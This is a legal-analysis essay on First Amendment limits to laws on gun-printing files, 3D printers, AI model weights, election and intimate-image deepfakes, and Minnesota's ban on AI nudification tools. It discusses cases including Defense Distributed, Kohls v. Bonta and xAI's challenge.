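The judges found two gaps in the complaint. First, it did not identify which files the statute covers. Phrases like "files concerning" the Liberator pistol could have meant an essay on gun law or a history of the pistol, which New Jersey's ban does not cover. Second, it did not explain concretely what the printable files express or to whom. It alleged that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract", which the judges treated as a conclusion rather than a fact.

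The finding about coverage was a little harsh, since the state had threatened this company over these files and the plaintiffs said that some of them were clearly covered. But the second gap would have defeated the complaint anyway, because in analyzing that gap, Krause assumed that the statute applied.

The court upheld the dismissal because the complaint pleaded too few facts. It did not hold that gun files in general fall outside the First Amendment, and it expressly declined to consider whether the properties of CAD and CAM files might give them First Amendment protection. It also did not decide whether the ban is content-based, a prior restraint or overbroad. It rejected a separate claim that the statute was too vague, because the ban covers a narrow category of files defined by what they can do. The dismissal is final for these plaintiffs, but someone else could sue with a fuller complaint.

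Both sides have described the result loosely. Everytown Law, which backed New Jersey in the case, titled its account *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier*, which goes well beyond the holding. The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) attributes the dismissal largely to technicalities and perceived factual gaps. That is more accurate, but the test is more than a technicality because it now binds federal trial judges in three states.

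### The petition to the Supreme Court

After the Third Circuit refused in April to rehear the case, the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to review it (No. 26-184). They ask whether New Jersey's court could keep the case after the Fifth Circuit had found the transfer unlawful, and whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more" or only code with additional signs of expressiveness.

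Blackman and Flores argue that the Third Circuit put the steps in the wrong order. Under *Junger*, function matters only when a judge weighs the government's reasons for restricting code. Under the new test, the judge considers function earlier, and a plaintiff who cannot show expression loses before the state has given any reasons. Blackman and Flores compare code with threats and incitement, which can cause real harm, yet judges still ask under what conditions the government may punish them. They also object that a plaintiff with an unfamiliar technology may need something like an expert report to get past the first motion to dismiss.

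The plaintiffs contend that the files "do not self-execute." A person needs other software, a machine, materials and some judgment to turn one into a gun, so the file is more like a blueprint. The Third Circuit did not rule on that comparison. In *Corley*, the need for a mouse click did not turn a program's function into speech. Printing and assembling a pistol takes more than a click, so the plaintiffs have a better argument than Corley had.

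The conflict with *Junger* is real, because Krause considered that ruling and declined to follow it. The alleged conflict with *Corley* is weaker. The judges in that case accepted that programmers can speak to each other in code, but they also held that instructions to a computer are never speech, and Krause used that part of the opinion. The petition's wording also obscures some of the disagreement. The Third Circuit would presumably agree that the First Amendment covers "communicative" code, but it objected that the plaintiffs had not shown that theirs was communicative.

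The choice between the two approaches mainly affects who has to produce evidence, and when. The Sixth Circuit's approach makes the government defend its rule even when the code is ransomware, a case it would almost certainly win. The Third Circuit's approach spares the government that work, but a judge may then throw out a good claim because the plaintiff described it badly. According to Blackman and Flores, two weeks after the Third Circuit's ruling, a federal judge in Florida applied the same five factors in *CTRLPew LLC v. Chiu* and denied temporary relief because the complaint lacked the necessary facts.

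In *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), New Jersey first waived its right to respond, and the U.S. Supreme Court then requested a response. The request suggests some interest but not much, since a single justice can make it (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). The docket lists the state's brief in opposition on November 25. As of December 2 the Court had neither granted nor denied review. Even if it takes the case, it could decide only the transfer question and send the suit back to Texas without ruling on code.

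### Printers that refuse to print guns

In California, it is illegal to print a gun without a manufacturing license, and people who knowingly distribute gun-printing code to unlicensed Californians can face a civil suit. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2047, which restricts what 3D printers, which are general-purpose machines, can do. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, said it "stops these weapons at the source", according to *Newsom Signs Sweeping California Gun-Safety Package, Drawing Praise From Legislators and Advocates* (2026).

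California's requirement that new 3D printers block gun printing may never take effect. According to CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), the state's Department of Justice must check every quarter, starting by July 2027, whether ASTM International, a private body that writes technical standards, has published a standard for this blocking technology. If it has, the department has 24 months to issue guidance with minimum performance requirements, and sellers may not offer new printers that fall short. If ASTM has published no such standard by July 2029, the department can stop checking. Printers that people already own are exempt, according to Udinmwen's *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (2026).

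The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) describes how blocking might work under an earlier draft of the bill, from June. Software would compare every file with a library of known gun designs before printing, and would also look for modified copies. A manufacturer could build the check into the printer's firmware, the software that runs the machine, or make the printer accept jobs only from one approved program. The state would set acceptable rates for both missed guns and wrongly blocked objects, and could not demand perfect detection. This duty is more modest than "ensure that the tool cannot" and much easier to defend, because a manufacturer could comply without blocking everything that looks suspicious.

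Legislators in New York, Washington and Colorado introduced similar bills, according to *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill* (Tom's Hardware). California is the second state to enact a mandate, according to an Everytown press release quoted in *California Mandates Safeguards Against 3D-Printed Guns* (2026), a post on the news forum Drudge Retort.

A draft of the bill made it a misdemeanor to disable the blocking software in order to make guns. The objection closest to free speech came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which argued that this would effectively criminalize third-party open-source firmware, which programmers publish and discuss much as Bernstein and Junger did with their code. The intent requirement would have protected most hobbyists, at least on paper. The legislature dropped the crime, but a printer that takes jobs only from one approved program would still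 shut out other people's software.

Critics have mostly attacked the accuracy of the technology. Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, argues that reliable detection is impossible because gun parts often have the same geometry as harmless parts, such as those in a model of a hand drill. Some of the objects a filter would wrongly block are expressive, such as a sculpture of a pistol or a toy gun for a costume. The legislature seems to have recognized this, because it exempted printers used exclusively to make props for the entertainment industry. A person making a costume at home may still be unable to print a replica gun that a film studio could print.

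Still, I think a free speech challenge to the printer rule would be hard to win. Most of what people print is brackets, hinges and drill housings, so most mistaken refusals would waste their time and money without suppressing any speech. Every mistaken refusal by an image generator, by contrast, blocks a picture. Unlike New Jersey's distribution rule, the printer rule also leaves people free to read, study and argue about gun files. A manufacturer who objected to installing the software would have trouble under the Third Circuit's test, since the software only controls when a machine stops.

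### Applying the test to model weights

If a state banned publishing the weights of any AI model that can break into computers by itself, and a developer sued in the Third Circuit, the developer would first have to show which parts of a release the law stops. A release usually includes the weights, some code to run them and a paper explaining the training. If the law stops only the weights, the paper is irrelevant, just as the notes on gun law were irrelevant in the New Jersey case.

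Training produces a model's weights, which no one writes line by line, and a separate program loads them to run the model. Weights are neither source code nor object code in the ordinary sense, so they raise the same problem as the CAD files that the judges declined to classify.

The developer's best evidence is the work of researchers who examine the weights themselves, because most other people only run the model. The complaint should name some of these researchers and describe their experiments, since a general claim that weights advance science would resemble the allegation that failed for the gun files.

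A developer who publishes a model's weights for other experts can point to Bernstein's example, while someone who loads the weights onto a computer is only giving a machine what it needs to run. It is harder to say who is communicating when the model answers its users, because the developer did not write the answers and may never learn of them.

A model's weights exist mainly to make it work, though a developer may publish them partly to support a scientific claim. People can barely read weights, but software can extract a good deal from them. Software can also turn a gun file into a picture of a gun, however, and the judges did not treat that as enough to make the file protected speech.

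On these facts, a developer's carefully written complaint would probably survive a motion to dismiss for research uses, but would have less chance for ordinary downloads. Any claim that survived would still face First Amendment scrutiny, and *Junger* and *Corley* both point to intermediate scrutiny.

A state could weaken the free speech claim further by exempting researchers. The test concerns the particular use that the law burdens, and a law that exempts expert study burdens mostly functional uses. But if an official decides who counts as a researcher, the exemption starts to resemble the encryption license in *Bernstein* and raises the same problems with discretion and deadlines.

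The analogy with gun files is weakest on output, because a gun file produces a gun and a language model mostly produces text. Krause distinguished sheet music from code on the ground that playing music is always expressive. A developer could argue that weights are closer to sheet music, at least when people use them to write and to get answers. The state would reply that people can also use the same weights to attack a hospital's network, which they cannot do with a score. The opinion tells judges to look at the particular use that the law burdens, but it does not otherwise settle how to treat a single file with both kinds of use.

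New Jersey's wording would also work badly in an AI law. Files that "may be used" to print a gun are a fairly specific category, and the judges relied on that when they rejected the vagueness claim. But a capable general-purpose model "may be used" for almost any crime that involves a computer, so a release rule with that wording could cover nearly every useful model. Legislators would need to define the dangerous ability and how to measure it, and they may have to wait for a technical standard, as California is doing with printers.

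## Laws against sharing deepfakes

A legislature that cannot define a dangerous ability can punish people who misuse a tool instead of restricting the tool itself. These use rules usually restrict less lawful speech than rules on the tool, but courts do not always uphold them. In 2025 a federal judge in Sacramento ruled against two California laws on election deepfakes, one a use rule and the other a rule for platforms. But state supreme courts have upheld laws against sharing a person's intimate images without consent.

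### One parody and two California laws

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political satire as "Mr Reagan," published a fake campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris, then vice president and a presidential candidate. An AI imitation of her voice boasted of hiding her "total incompetence." Kohls put the word "parody" in the title. Elon Musk reposted the video without saying it was a parody, and it drew more than 100 million views. Governor Gavin Newsom said such a video should be illegal and signed two bills on September 17. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him.

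AB 2839 barred people from knowingly distributing, with malice, election messages that contained "materially deceptive" media, meaning digitally made or altered content that a reasonable person would mistake for an authentic record. Malice meant knowing the content was false or recklessly disregarding the truth. The law covered fakes likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances of winning, or to make people wrongly distrust an election result. Anyone who received such a message could sue for damages. Candidates could post fakes of themselves, and satirists could post parodies, if they attached a disclaimer.

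AB 2655 regulated distribution by imposing duties on online platforms with at least a million California users. A platform had to let Californians report election fakes and answer each report within 36 hours. It had 72 hours to remove a reported fake during the 120 days before an election, or to label it in some other cases. These duties applied only if the platform knew the content met the law's definition or recklessly disregarded that fact. The law exempted satire and parody but did not define them.

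### Why the rule for speakers failed

On October 2, 2024, Judge John Mendez suspended AB 2839 because it probably violated the First Amendment. California did not appeal. The satirical website The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert, a lawyer who wanted to repost political fakes, later joined the case. On August 29, 2025, Mendez ruled for all three challengers in *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025).

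Both sides accepted that strict scrutiny applied, because the law singled out speech about candidates and elections. Mendez also found that the law discriminated by viewpoint, because it banned fakes that hurt a candidate but not equally deceptive ones that helped her.

California compared AB 2839 to laws against defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment has long allowed, but Judge Mendez thought the resemblance was too loose. AB 2839 punished content "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or "electoral prospects", even if no harm followed. Fraud requires that someone rely on a lie and be harmed by it, and AB 2839 did not. Mendez also thought that intent to deceive was not enough to justify the law. He read *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Supreme Court threw out the conviction of a man who had lied about winning the Medal of Honor, as protecting even knowing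 falsehoods unless they cause some further harm. He objected most to the right to sue. A defamation plaintiff must be the person whose reputation suffered, but AB 2839 let anyone who had seen the video sue.

Mendez agreed with the state that election deepfakes threaten a compelling interest, citing the robocall that imitated President Biden's voice and urged New Hampshire voters to stay home from the 2024 primary. But the law failed because California had not tried anything milder. Mendez suggested that the state could punish only lies about the time, place and manner of voting and false speech that actually intimidates voters or interferes with voting, or let only the injured candidate sue. He also pointed to fact-checking tools such as Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add corrections to posts.

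California's expert had testified that deepfakes spread too quickly for governments to counter and that people keep believing them. The state lost this dispute partly because it had the burden of proof. The evidence on existing laws is also less reassuring than Mendez implied. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant behind the Biden robocall $6 million, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of every criminal charge.

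The required disclaimer was also a problem because its text would have filled the whole screen in many videos, which Mendez wrote "would kill the joke." He added that smaller text would not have been enough, because the state would still be making satirists label their work while more harmful fakes carried no label.

Finally, he found the law too vague. A fake speech about open borders might please a candidate's base and alienate other voters, so nobody could know in advance whether it would harm her prospects. At the hearing, the state's lawyer would not say whether the law covered the Harris video.

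California had also argued that *Moody* required the court to weigh the law's valid applications against its invalid ones. Mendez replied that a law that discriminates by viewpoint does so in every application. He took that reasoning from a 2019 Supreme Court case on "immoral" trademarks. If other judges agree, challengers to laws like this one can avoid most of that laborious comparison. This reasoning would help them less against a viewpoint-neutral rule, such as a ban on all sexual fakes of real people.

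The order binds only state officials, and only in their dealings with the named plaintiffs. It does not directly stop a private recipient from suing another satirist under AB 2839, although the satirist could cite Mendez's opinion in defense.

### Why the rule for platforms failed

X Corp., the company behind X, and the video site Rumble also challenged AB 2655, and they won under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. This 1996 federal law bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, and it overrides inconsistent state law. In the same court's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), issued on August 20, Mendez held that Section 230 displaced AB 2655 as applied to the two companies, and he did not reach their First Amendment claims.

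*Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), filed by the conservative legal group Alliance Defending Freedom, sets out Mendez's reasoning. He reasoned that publishers decide whether to take down posts, so a state that makes a platform liable for leaving a post up treats it as the publisher. He compared adding a label to editing. He also found that requiring platforms to build a reporting channel made them liable over the means they offer for restricting content, which another part of Section 230 protects. The label requirement seems the hardest of these to decide, because the words on a label would be the platform's own and not a user's.

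The first draft of California's bill said that it did not alter anyone's rights under Section 230, but legislators deleted that sentence within weeks. A state senate committee then predicted a legal challenge.

Rumble also had evidence that it could not apply the law accurately. Its staff review videos by hand, and users upload about 12,000 hours of video a day. To judge a single report, a reviewer might need to know what a city council candidate had or had not said. The law penalized platforms for leaving up too much but never for removing too much, so the safe course was to delete most of what people reported. The provider in the capability draft has the same incentive.

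On appeal, California argues that AB 2655 does not treat platforms as publishers because it leaves them no editorial discretion over the covered fakes. The challengers answer that Section 230 forbids taking away a publisher's discretion. California filed its notice of appeal in September 2025 and its opening brief in January 2026, and the challengers responded in March. The issues listed in their brief concern only AB 2655. The state has agreed not to enforce that law against any online service, but the agreement ends if the Ninth Circuit throws out the Section 230 ruling. The judges would then have to consider the First Amendment, and the challengers say California has conceded that strict scrutiny applies.

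Section 230 offers less to a company whose own AI tool makes the picture, because the immunity covers information that comes from somebody else.

### Minnesota's law and the wrong plaintiffs

Minnesota's election deepfake law restricts use more narrowly than AB 2839 but punishes violations more harshly. It applies only if the person sharing the deepfake intends to injure a candidate or influence an election. A first offense carries up to 90 days in jail, and some repeat offenses carry up to five years in prison. Since 2024, a state or local candidate convicted under the law forfeits the nomination or office.

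Kohls sued here too, together with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had reposted Musk's copy of the Harris video. In *Order Denying Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled that Kohls lacked standing because he had not shown that the law threatened him with any injury. The law covers only fakes so realistic that a reasonable person would believe them, and Provinzino concluded that no reasonable person would believe Kohls's videos because he labels them as parody.

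Mendez interpreted a similar phrase to cover Kohls's videos. The statutes partly explain the difference. California's law had a special provision for labeled parody, which implied that parody was otherwise illegal, and the state's lawyers had said that a voter might think the Harris video was real. Minnesota's lawyers argued for a narrow reading of their own law, which removed the most sympathetic challenger from the case.

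Franson had standing because she had shared the video without a label. Her request for an injunction still failed because of her 16-month delay, which counted against her partly because she had voted for the law and so had known about it from the start. The Eighth Circuit affirmed on February 9, 2026. It rejected Franson's argument that the 2024 amendments had restarted the clock, saying they had changed only the timing and penalty provisions, according to the opinion as quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy. Provinzino's order lists a third change. The original law applied to someone who "reasonably should know" that an item was fake, and the amended one requires knowledge or reckless disregard. The Eighth Circuit's omission of this change probably made no difference, since the change narrowed the law and gave Franson less to fear.

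The plaintiffs' lawyers told the Eighth Circuit that they wanted guidance on the First Amendment, but the judges declined to give any. Delay hurt the plaintiffs' case, and it has since hurt xAI's too. A judge cited xAI's delay in September 2026 when he refused to suspend Minnesota's ban on nudification tools, according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

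Minnesota may have trouble proving that counterspeech does not work against deepfakes. One of its two expert declarations on the subject cited nonexistent articles generated by ChatGPT, and Judge Provinzino excluded it. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024) reports that the Eighth Circuit refused to rehear the appeal and that the trial court is holding the case for possible coordination with a suit by X Corp.

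X Corp. sued in 2025, citing the First Amendment and Section 230. Provinzino paused the constitutional claims while Kohls's appeal was pending but let the Section 230 claim proceed, according to Internet Cases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). In December she dismissed that claim for lack of standing. X had offered no evidence that it spreads deepfakes in order to injure a candidate or sway an election, and its lawyer admitted this, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. X amended its challenge, and the attorney general has asked the judge to dismiss the new version, arguing that X still faces no credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

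The intent requirement has therefore made the statute harder to challenge, which its drafters may not have planned. A platform that does not care why its users post things cannot easily commit the crime, so it cannot easily show standing to challenge the law. By contrast, a company that must change its product to comply with a capability rule plainly has standing.

### Intimate images and *State v. Casillas*

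Michael Casillas used a former girlfriend's passwords to get into her accounts, where he found a video of her having sex with another man. He sent it to dozens of people. Minnesota prosecuted him under a law against spreading private sexual images without consent. The state's court of appeals found the law overbroad, partly because it did not require intent to cause harm.

The Minnesota Supreme Court disagreed in *State v. Casillas* (2020). It refused to treat the images as unprotected speech, because an ordinary nude photograph is not necessarily obscene and the justices did not want to create a new exception for invasions of privacy. They did not decide whether the law was content-based, because it would survive strict scrutiny anyway.

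The compelling interest was easy to show. Victims had lost jobs and suffered lasting psychological damage, and nobody can recall a picture once it has spread online. The court then found the law narrow enough for several reasons:

- It defines which sexual images count, and the person in them must be identifiable.
- The defendant must share the image intentionally, and must know or have reason to know that the person depicted does not consent.
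- He must also have known, or had reason to know, that the person expected privacy when the image was made or obtained.
- Seven exemptions cover such things as police work, medical treatment, reports of a crime, images from public or commercial settings, and matters of public interest.

Most of the material that remains under these conditions is private and contributes nothing to public debate. The Supreme Court protects such speech less strongly than speech on public issues.

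Other state courts have also upheld such laws, though under different levels of scrutiny. Courts in Vermont and Indiana applied strict scrutiny, while the Illinois court applied intermediate scrutiny because it saw its state's law as a neutral protection of privacy. The Vermont court upheld the statute but dismissed the charge, because the prosecution had not shown, as the law required, that the woman could reasonably expect privacy in photographs she had sent to a man she was not in a relationship with.

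*Casillas* doesn't apply straightforwardly to deepfakes. The law in that case protected a private moment that someone had recorded. A fake nude doesn't record a real moment, and its maker may have started from a public profile picture, so there may be no expectation of privacy to violate. The humiliation may be just as bad, but a state defending a deepfake law has to describe the harm as one to dignity, reputation or control over one's own body. Those descriptions are reasonable but newer, and the Supreme Court has not said whether preventing such harms is a compelling interest.

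### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, covers both real and fake images. Its criminal part regulates use, and its takedown part regulates platforms.

The criminal part punishes a person who knowingly publishes an intimate image of an identifiable person online. For fakes, it uses the term "digital forgery," meaning an image that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic one. Prosecutors in a case about an adult must show that:

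- the person depicted had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting;
- the image is not a matter of public concern;
- the defendant intended to cause harm, or did cause it.

If the image is real, prosecutors must also show that someone obtained or made it in circumstances where the defendant knew, or should have known, that the person shown reasonably expected privacy. If it is fake, they must instead show that the person did not consent to its publication. The offense for fakes requires no expectation of privacy, so it avoids the difficulty with *Casillas*. Separate conditions apply to images of minors. The maximum sentence is two years for images of adults and three for images of minors. The act also punishes some threats to publish.

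A defendant could still argue that "causes harm" covers people who intended none. But the exclusion for public concern avoids much of the problem with AB 2839, because it removes the disputed political cases before a jury considers harm.

The takedown requirement is more open to challenge. A covered platform must remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted, and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a process, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces the requirement. Section 230 does not prevent this, because Congress can limit an immunity it created.

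Civil liberties groups objected to the takedown duty before the bill passed. The exclusions for public concern and public exposure apply only to the criminal part of the act. The act also gives the person who posted an image no right to contest its removal, though copyright law does. A platform that removes a lawful picture in good faith is safe from liability, while one that keeps an unlawful picture risks a penalty. The same incentive troubled Mendez in AB 2655, which gave platforms more time to remove content. The government would answer that reviewers can usually recognize a nude without researching what a candidate once said. That is true, but they can't tell from a photograph whether the person shown consented.

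### State of mind and subject matter

A stricter knowledge requirement does not guarantee that a law will survive. California's election law required malice and was struck down, while Minnesota's intimate-image law was upheld even though it requires only that the defendant had reason to know the victim objected. That lower standard may not last long, because the Supreme Court held in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) that a state cannot punish someone for threats without showing at least recklessness. A defendant in an intimate-image case could ask for the same protection.

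The subject of the speech mattered more, because election fakes are about people who hold or seek power, and the Supreme Court protects campaign speech more strongly than any other kind. A law against them also gives an official, a judge or a rival candidate a say over which attacks on a politician are legal. AB 2839 could have avoided the viewpoint problem by banning flattering fakes too, but it would then have restricted even more political speech.

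The harms also differ. A shared intimate image injures a particular person as soon as others see it, and a jury can decide whether that happened. A campaign deepfake causes harm by changing what voters believe and do, so a court has to predict how they will react. Mendez credited studies finding that deepfakes influence voters, but the challengers' expert in the AB 2655 case concluded that the measured effects were small or statistically insignificant compared with those of false text.

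Exemptions helped the law in *Casillas* but hurt California's. Those in *Casillas* excluded whole situations, such as a victim showing the picture to a doctor. California set different terms for candidates, broadcasters and satirists, most of which required a label. Mendez treated the differences as discrimination among speakers and the satirists' label as compelled speech. A legislature that wants to protect parody does better to define the offense to exclude it, as Minnesota's reasonable-person test does.

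### Making an image and keeping it

None of these laws punishes making a fake without sharing it. The closest Supreme Court case is *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). Congress had extended the ban on child sexual abuse material to images that only "appear to be" of a minor, including wholly computer-generated images and films with adult actors who look young.

The Court struck the extension down. Its earlier decisions had allowed bans on real abuse material, even material with some artistic value, because producing it harms a child, but a wholly virtual image records no crime. The government argued that virtual images might encourage abusers, and that real ones would become harder to prosecute if defendants could claim they were fake. The justices replied that a state may not ban lawful speech to get at unlawful speech, and that a mere tendency to encourage crime does not justify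 a ban. Justice Thomas agreed with the result but warned that better technology might one day make the argument about prosecution convincing. Today's image generators make that possibility much more plausible.

In *Ashcroft*, the Court did not rule on a separate ban on images made by altering pictures of real, identifiable children. It observed that these images harm actual children and so are closer to unprotected child pornography. In 2014 the Eighth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and upheld a conviction for a composite that put a real girl's face on a picture of adults. For deepfakes of real people, that ruling may be a more useful precedent than the rest of *Ashcroft*.

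Congress responded to *Ashcroft* in 2003 with a law against obscene images of minors, including minors who do not exist. In 2024, federal prosecutors used it to charge Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, with producing, distributing and possessing such images. They alleged that he made them with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people can run on their own computers. They also charged him with sending some of the images to a 15-year-old boy.

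In February 2025 Judge James Peterson dismissed the possession charge in *United States v. Anderegg* and let the others proceed. He relied on *Stanley v. Georgia*, the 1969 Supreme Court ruling that a state cannot punish a person for keeping obscene films at home. The Court refused in 1990 to extend that right to child sexual abuse material, but its reasons concerned the real children in the pictures. Peterson concluded that *Stanley* still protected private possession of obscene images that depict no actual child. The government appealed to the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court.

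The ruling is narrow. *Stanley* protects keeping obscene material at home, but the Supreme Court has since let Congress ban carrying it across state lines, even for private use. Someone who asks an online service for an obscene image receives it over a network, so the protection fits best when the person runs the model on a home computer. Even then the right is odd, because under Peterson's ruling the government may still prosecute the same person for making the file.

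A private fake nude of a real adult falls between these cases. It usually isn't obscene, so the law used against Anderegg would not cover it. It depicts a real person, which *Ashcroft* treated as important, at least for children. But the injury in *Casillas* came from other people seeing the video, and a woman who never learns of a private fake has not suffered that injury. To punish its maker, a state would have to argue that making the image is itself wrong, or that the risk of a leak justifies punishment before anyone else sees it.

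## Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

In February 2026, three women told a Minnesota House committee that a man they knew had used AI to turn photographs of them and dozens of other women into pornography. Laws against sharing intimate images do little about someone who makes and keeps them, so the legislature banned the tools. H.F. 1606 passed with one dissenting vote and took effect on August 1. xAI, which makes the image tool Grok Imagine, had sued days earlier, and its lawsuit is the most direct test so far of a law restricting what AI models can do. By early December, no court had decided whether the law violates the First Amendment.

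### What the statute prohibits

The scope of the act, now section 325E.91 of the state's statutes, depends on the definition of "nudify." Under the text in the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, a tool nudifies an image if it makes the image show an intimate part that an original picture of an identifiable person did not show. The result must also be realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe the body part is that person's. The definition seems to be written for users who start from a photograph. If a user types only a celebrity's name, a court would have to decide whether any existing photograph of the celebrity can serve as the original.

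The act takes its definition of "intimate part" from the state's law on sex crimes. The definition covers the genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast "of a human being," according to Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on*. The inner thigh belongs in a sex-crimes law, which uses the list to define where touching someone can be a crime. But when applied to pictures, the same list covers images of runners and swimmers, and arguably of a man's bare chest.

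The act contains three prohibitions:

- Anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service must not allow a user to access, download or use it to nudify an image.
- The owner must not nudify an image for a user.
- Nobody may advertise or promote a service that does these things.

For a hosted service like Grok Imagine, the first prohibition restricts what the model can do. The word "download" means it also restricts distribution, so it could apply to a website that hosts other people's image models. Such a host could invoke Section 230, which the act leaves intact. A developer that publishes its own model weights is in a worse position. It may still own the model but no longer controls it, and on a literal reading, each fake that a stranger makes could count as a violation by the developer.

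The act exempts any service that requires a user's "technical skill," meaning that the user must apply substantial individual skill and judgment to shape the output. Photoshop therefore stays legal, even for someone who uses it to make a convincing nude of a neighbor. The exemption depends on the user's skill rather than the consent of the person depicted, which makes sense only if the main problem is how easy the new tools are to use. It is unclear whether the exemption covers running an image model on a home computer, because installing the model takes skill but asking it for a picture may not.

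A person depicted in an unlawful image can sue for up to three times actual damages, plus punitive damages, a court order and attorney fees. Davis and Pampuch (2026), in *Nudification technology*, the nonpartisan summary for the state House, write that this right belongs to a person injured by the violation. But the law's text gives it to anyone the image depicts, which on its face includes a woman who requested the image herself.

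The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The penalty applies to each use of the tool, not each view of the picture, although Gizmodo suggests that a viral fake could multiply the fines.

### Shirtless men, swimsuits and consent

xAI does not contest the state's interest in stopping people from distributing fake nudes of someone who has not consented. It objects to what else the act covers. One of its examples is a generated picture of two politicians, J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie, as sumo wrestlers. The U.S. Justice Department offered another, a shirtless man in a swimming pool, in a statement it filed on August 18. The department took no position on whether the judge should suspend the act, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban*.

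Minnesota largely accepts the point about swimwear. In its August filing, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office contrasted a competitive swimmer photographed in a Speedo with a fully clothed person whom a tool depicts in one. It said the law reaches only the second picture, because that person never chose to appear that way. This interest is coherent, and many people would be upset to find that a colleague had made a picture of them in a bikini. But it extends the law well beyond nudes, to pictures that no court has treated as unprotected. It also gives no reason to stop a shop from using a photo a customer uploaded of herself in a sweater to show her how she would look in a swimsuit.

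As a fallback, the state argued that its supreme court could read "intimate part" narrowly, and it suggested that the federal judge ask that court if in doubt. A court could plausibly read "breast" to exclude a man's chest, but "inner thigh" is harder to read narrowly.

Minnesota argues that the law's realism requirement protects satire, since nobody mistakes a parody for fact. A similar argument led to Christopher Kohls's removal from his challenge to the state's election deepfake law. But Kohls had labeled his videos as parody, whereas a company breaks the nudification law when its tool produces the image, before anyone has added a caption. The realism test also applies to the body, not the scene, so a viewer may know that Christie never entered a sumo ring and still believe the torso is his. Minnesota also argued that a satirist could make the shirtless strongman in Photoshop, thereby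 conceding that a realistic AI version would be illegal.

xAI's lawyer, Robert Dunn, told the court that the state would punish the company "for allowing a user to nudify themselves." Minnesota replied that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. It borrowed this reasoning from *Green*, where the judges said a teacher barred from decrypting a DVD could still play it in class.

That reply works for a couple who can take the picture with a phone, but not for a picture that no camera can take, such as a patient's preview of her body after breast reconstruction. A judge applying intermediate scrutiny might accept the loss of such images as small. Under strict scrutiny, it would be a serious problem for the law, because a consent exception is an obvious way to restrict less speech.

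### Whether xAI is defending speech

Minnesota first argues that xAI is not speaking, noting that xAI's own complaint calls Grok Imagine a tool and its output "images and videos that users create." xAI cites, among other cases, *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on paper and ink. Paper and ink are not speech, but burdening them burdens newspapers. Minnesota answers that the newspaper itself was speaking, which makes its position different from that of a company whose customers may speak.

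Minnesota objects that xAI cannot stand in for customers it bans and sues. That is persuasive for users who want to humiliate someone, but an overbreadth claim concerns users whose pictures are lawful, and xAI's interests match those of only some of them. The company wants to sell shirtless and swimwear edits, so it has good reason to defend them. But xAI states in its declaration that its rules forbid nudifying real people. If they forbid it even with consent, xAI is poorly placed to complain that Minnesota stops a woman from making a nude image of herself.

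A user could settle this by suing, and Minnesota says users are free to do so. Embarrassment might deter them, since few people would want to be named in a lawsuit about generating nudes of themselves. A satirist or a portrait artist would be a better plaintiff.

If a court reaches the merits, the state's main argument is that the act regulates what a tool can do. The state cites *Corley*, *Green* and *Defense Distributed*, but it overstates the last by saying that the Third Circuit found gun code not expressive. The court held only that the plaintiffs had not shown that it was. *Corley* is the most useful of these to the state, but the ban on DeCSS in that case applied because the program unlocked discs, whatever film was on them. Minnesota's act applies because of what the resulting picture depicts, and the forbidden function can't be described without describing the picture.

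Minnesota replies that nudity is not inherently expressive, citing decisions on nude dancing. Those cases concerned nudity in clubs, and pictures are a more traditional form of expression. The state has a stronger argument that the act treats politicians and pop stars alike. The challengers to California's election law avoided having to weigh its lawful applications against its unlawful ones, but xAI would struggle to do the same because Minnesota's act doesn't discriminate by viewpoint. A judge could reasonably find the act content-based and still reject a facial challenge after weighing its applications.

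The state also argues that the act's target is narrow. Because xAI concedes that it can switch off the feature selectively, the state calls the act "targeted blocking," a less restrictive method than a ban. The phrase comes from *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), where the Supreme Court preferred a rule that let each household ask its cable company to block sexual channels, while willing viewers could keep watching. Minnesota's block applies to everybody, so *Playboy* fits xAI's position better than the state's. But the concession still hurts xAI's case, because it means that xAI can comply without affecting the tool's ordinary uses.

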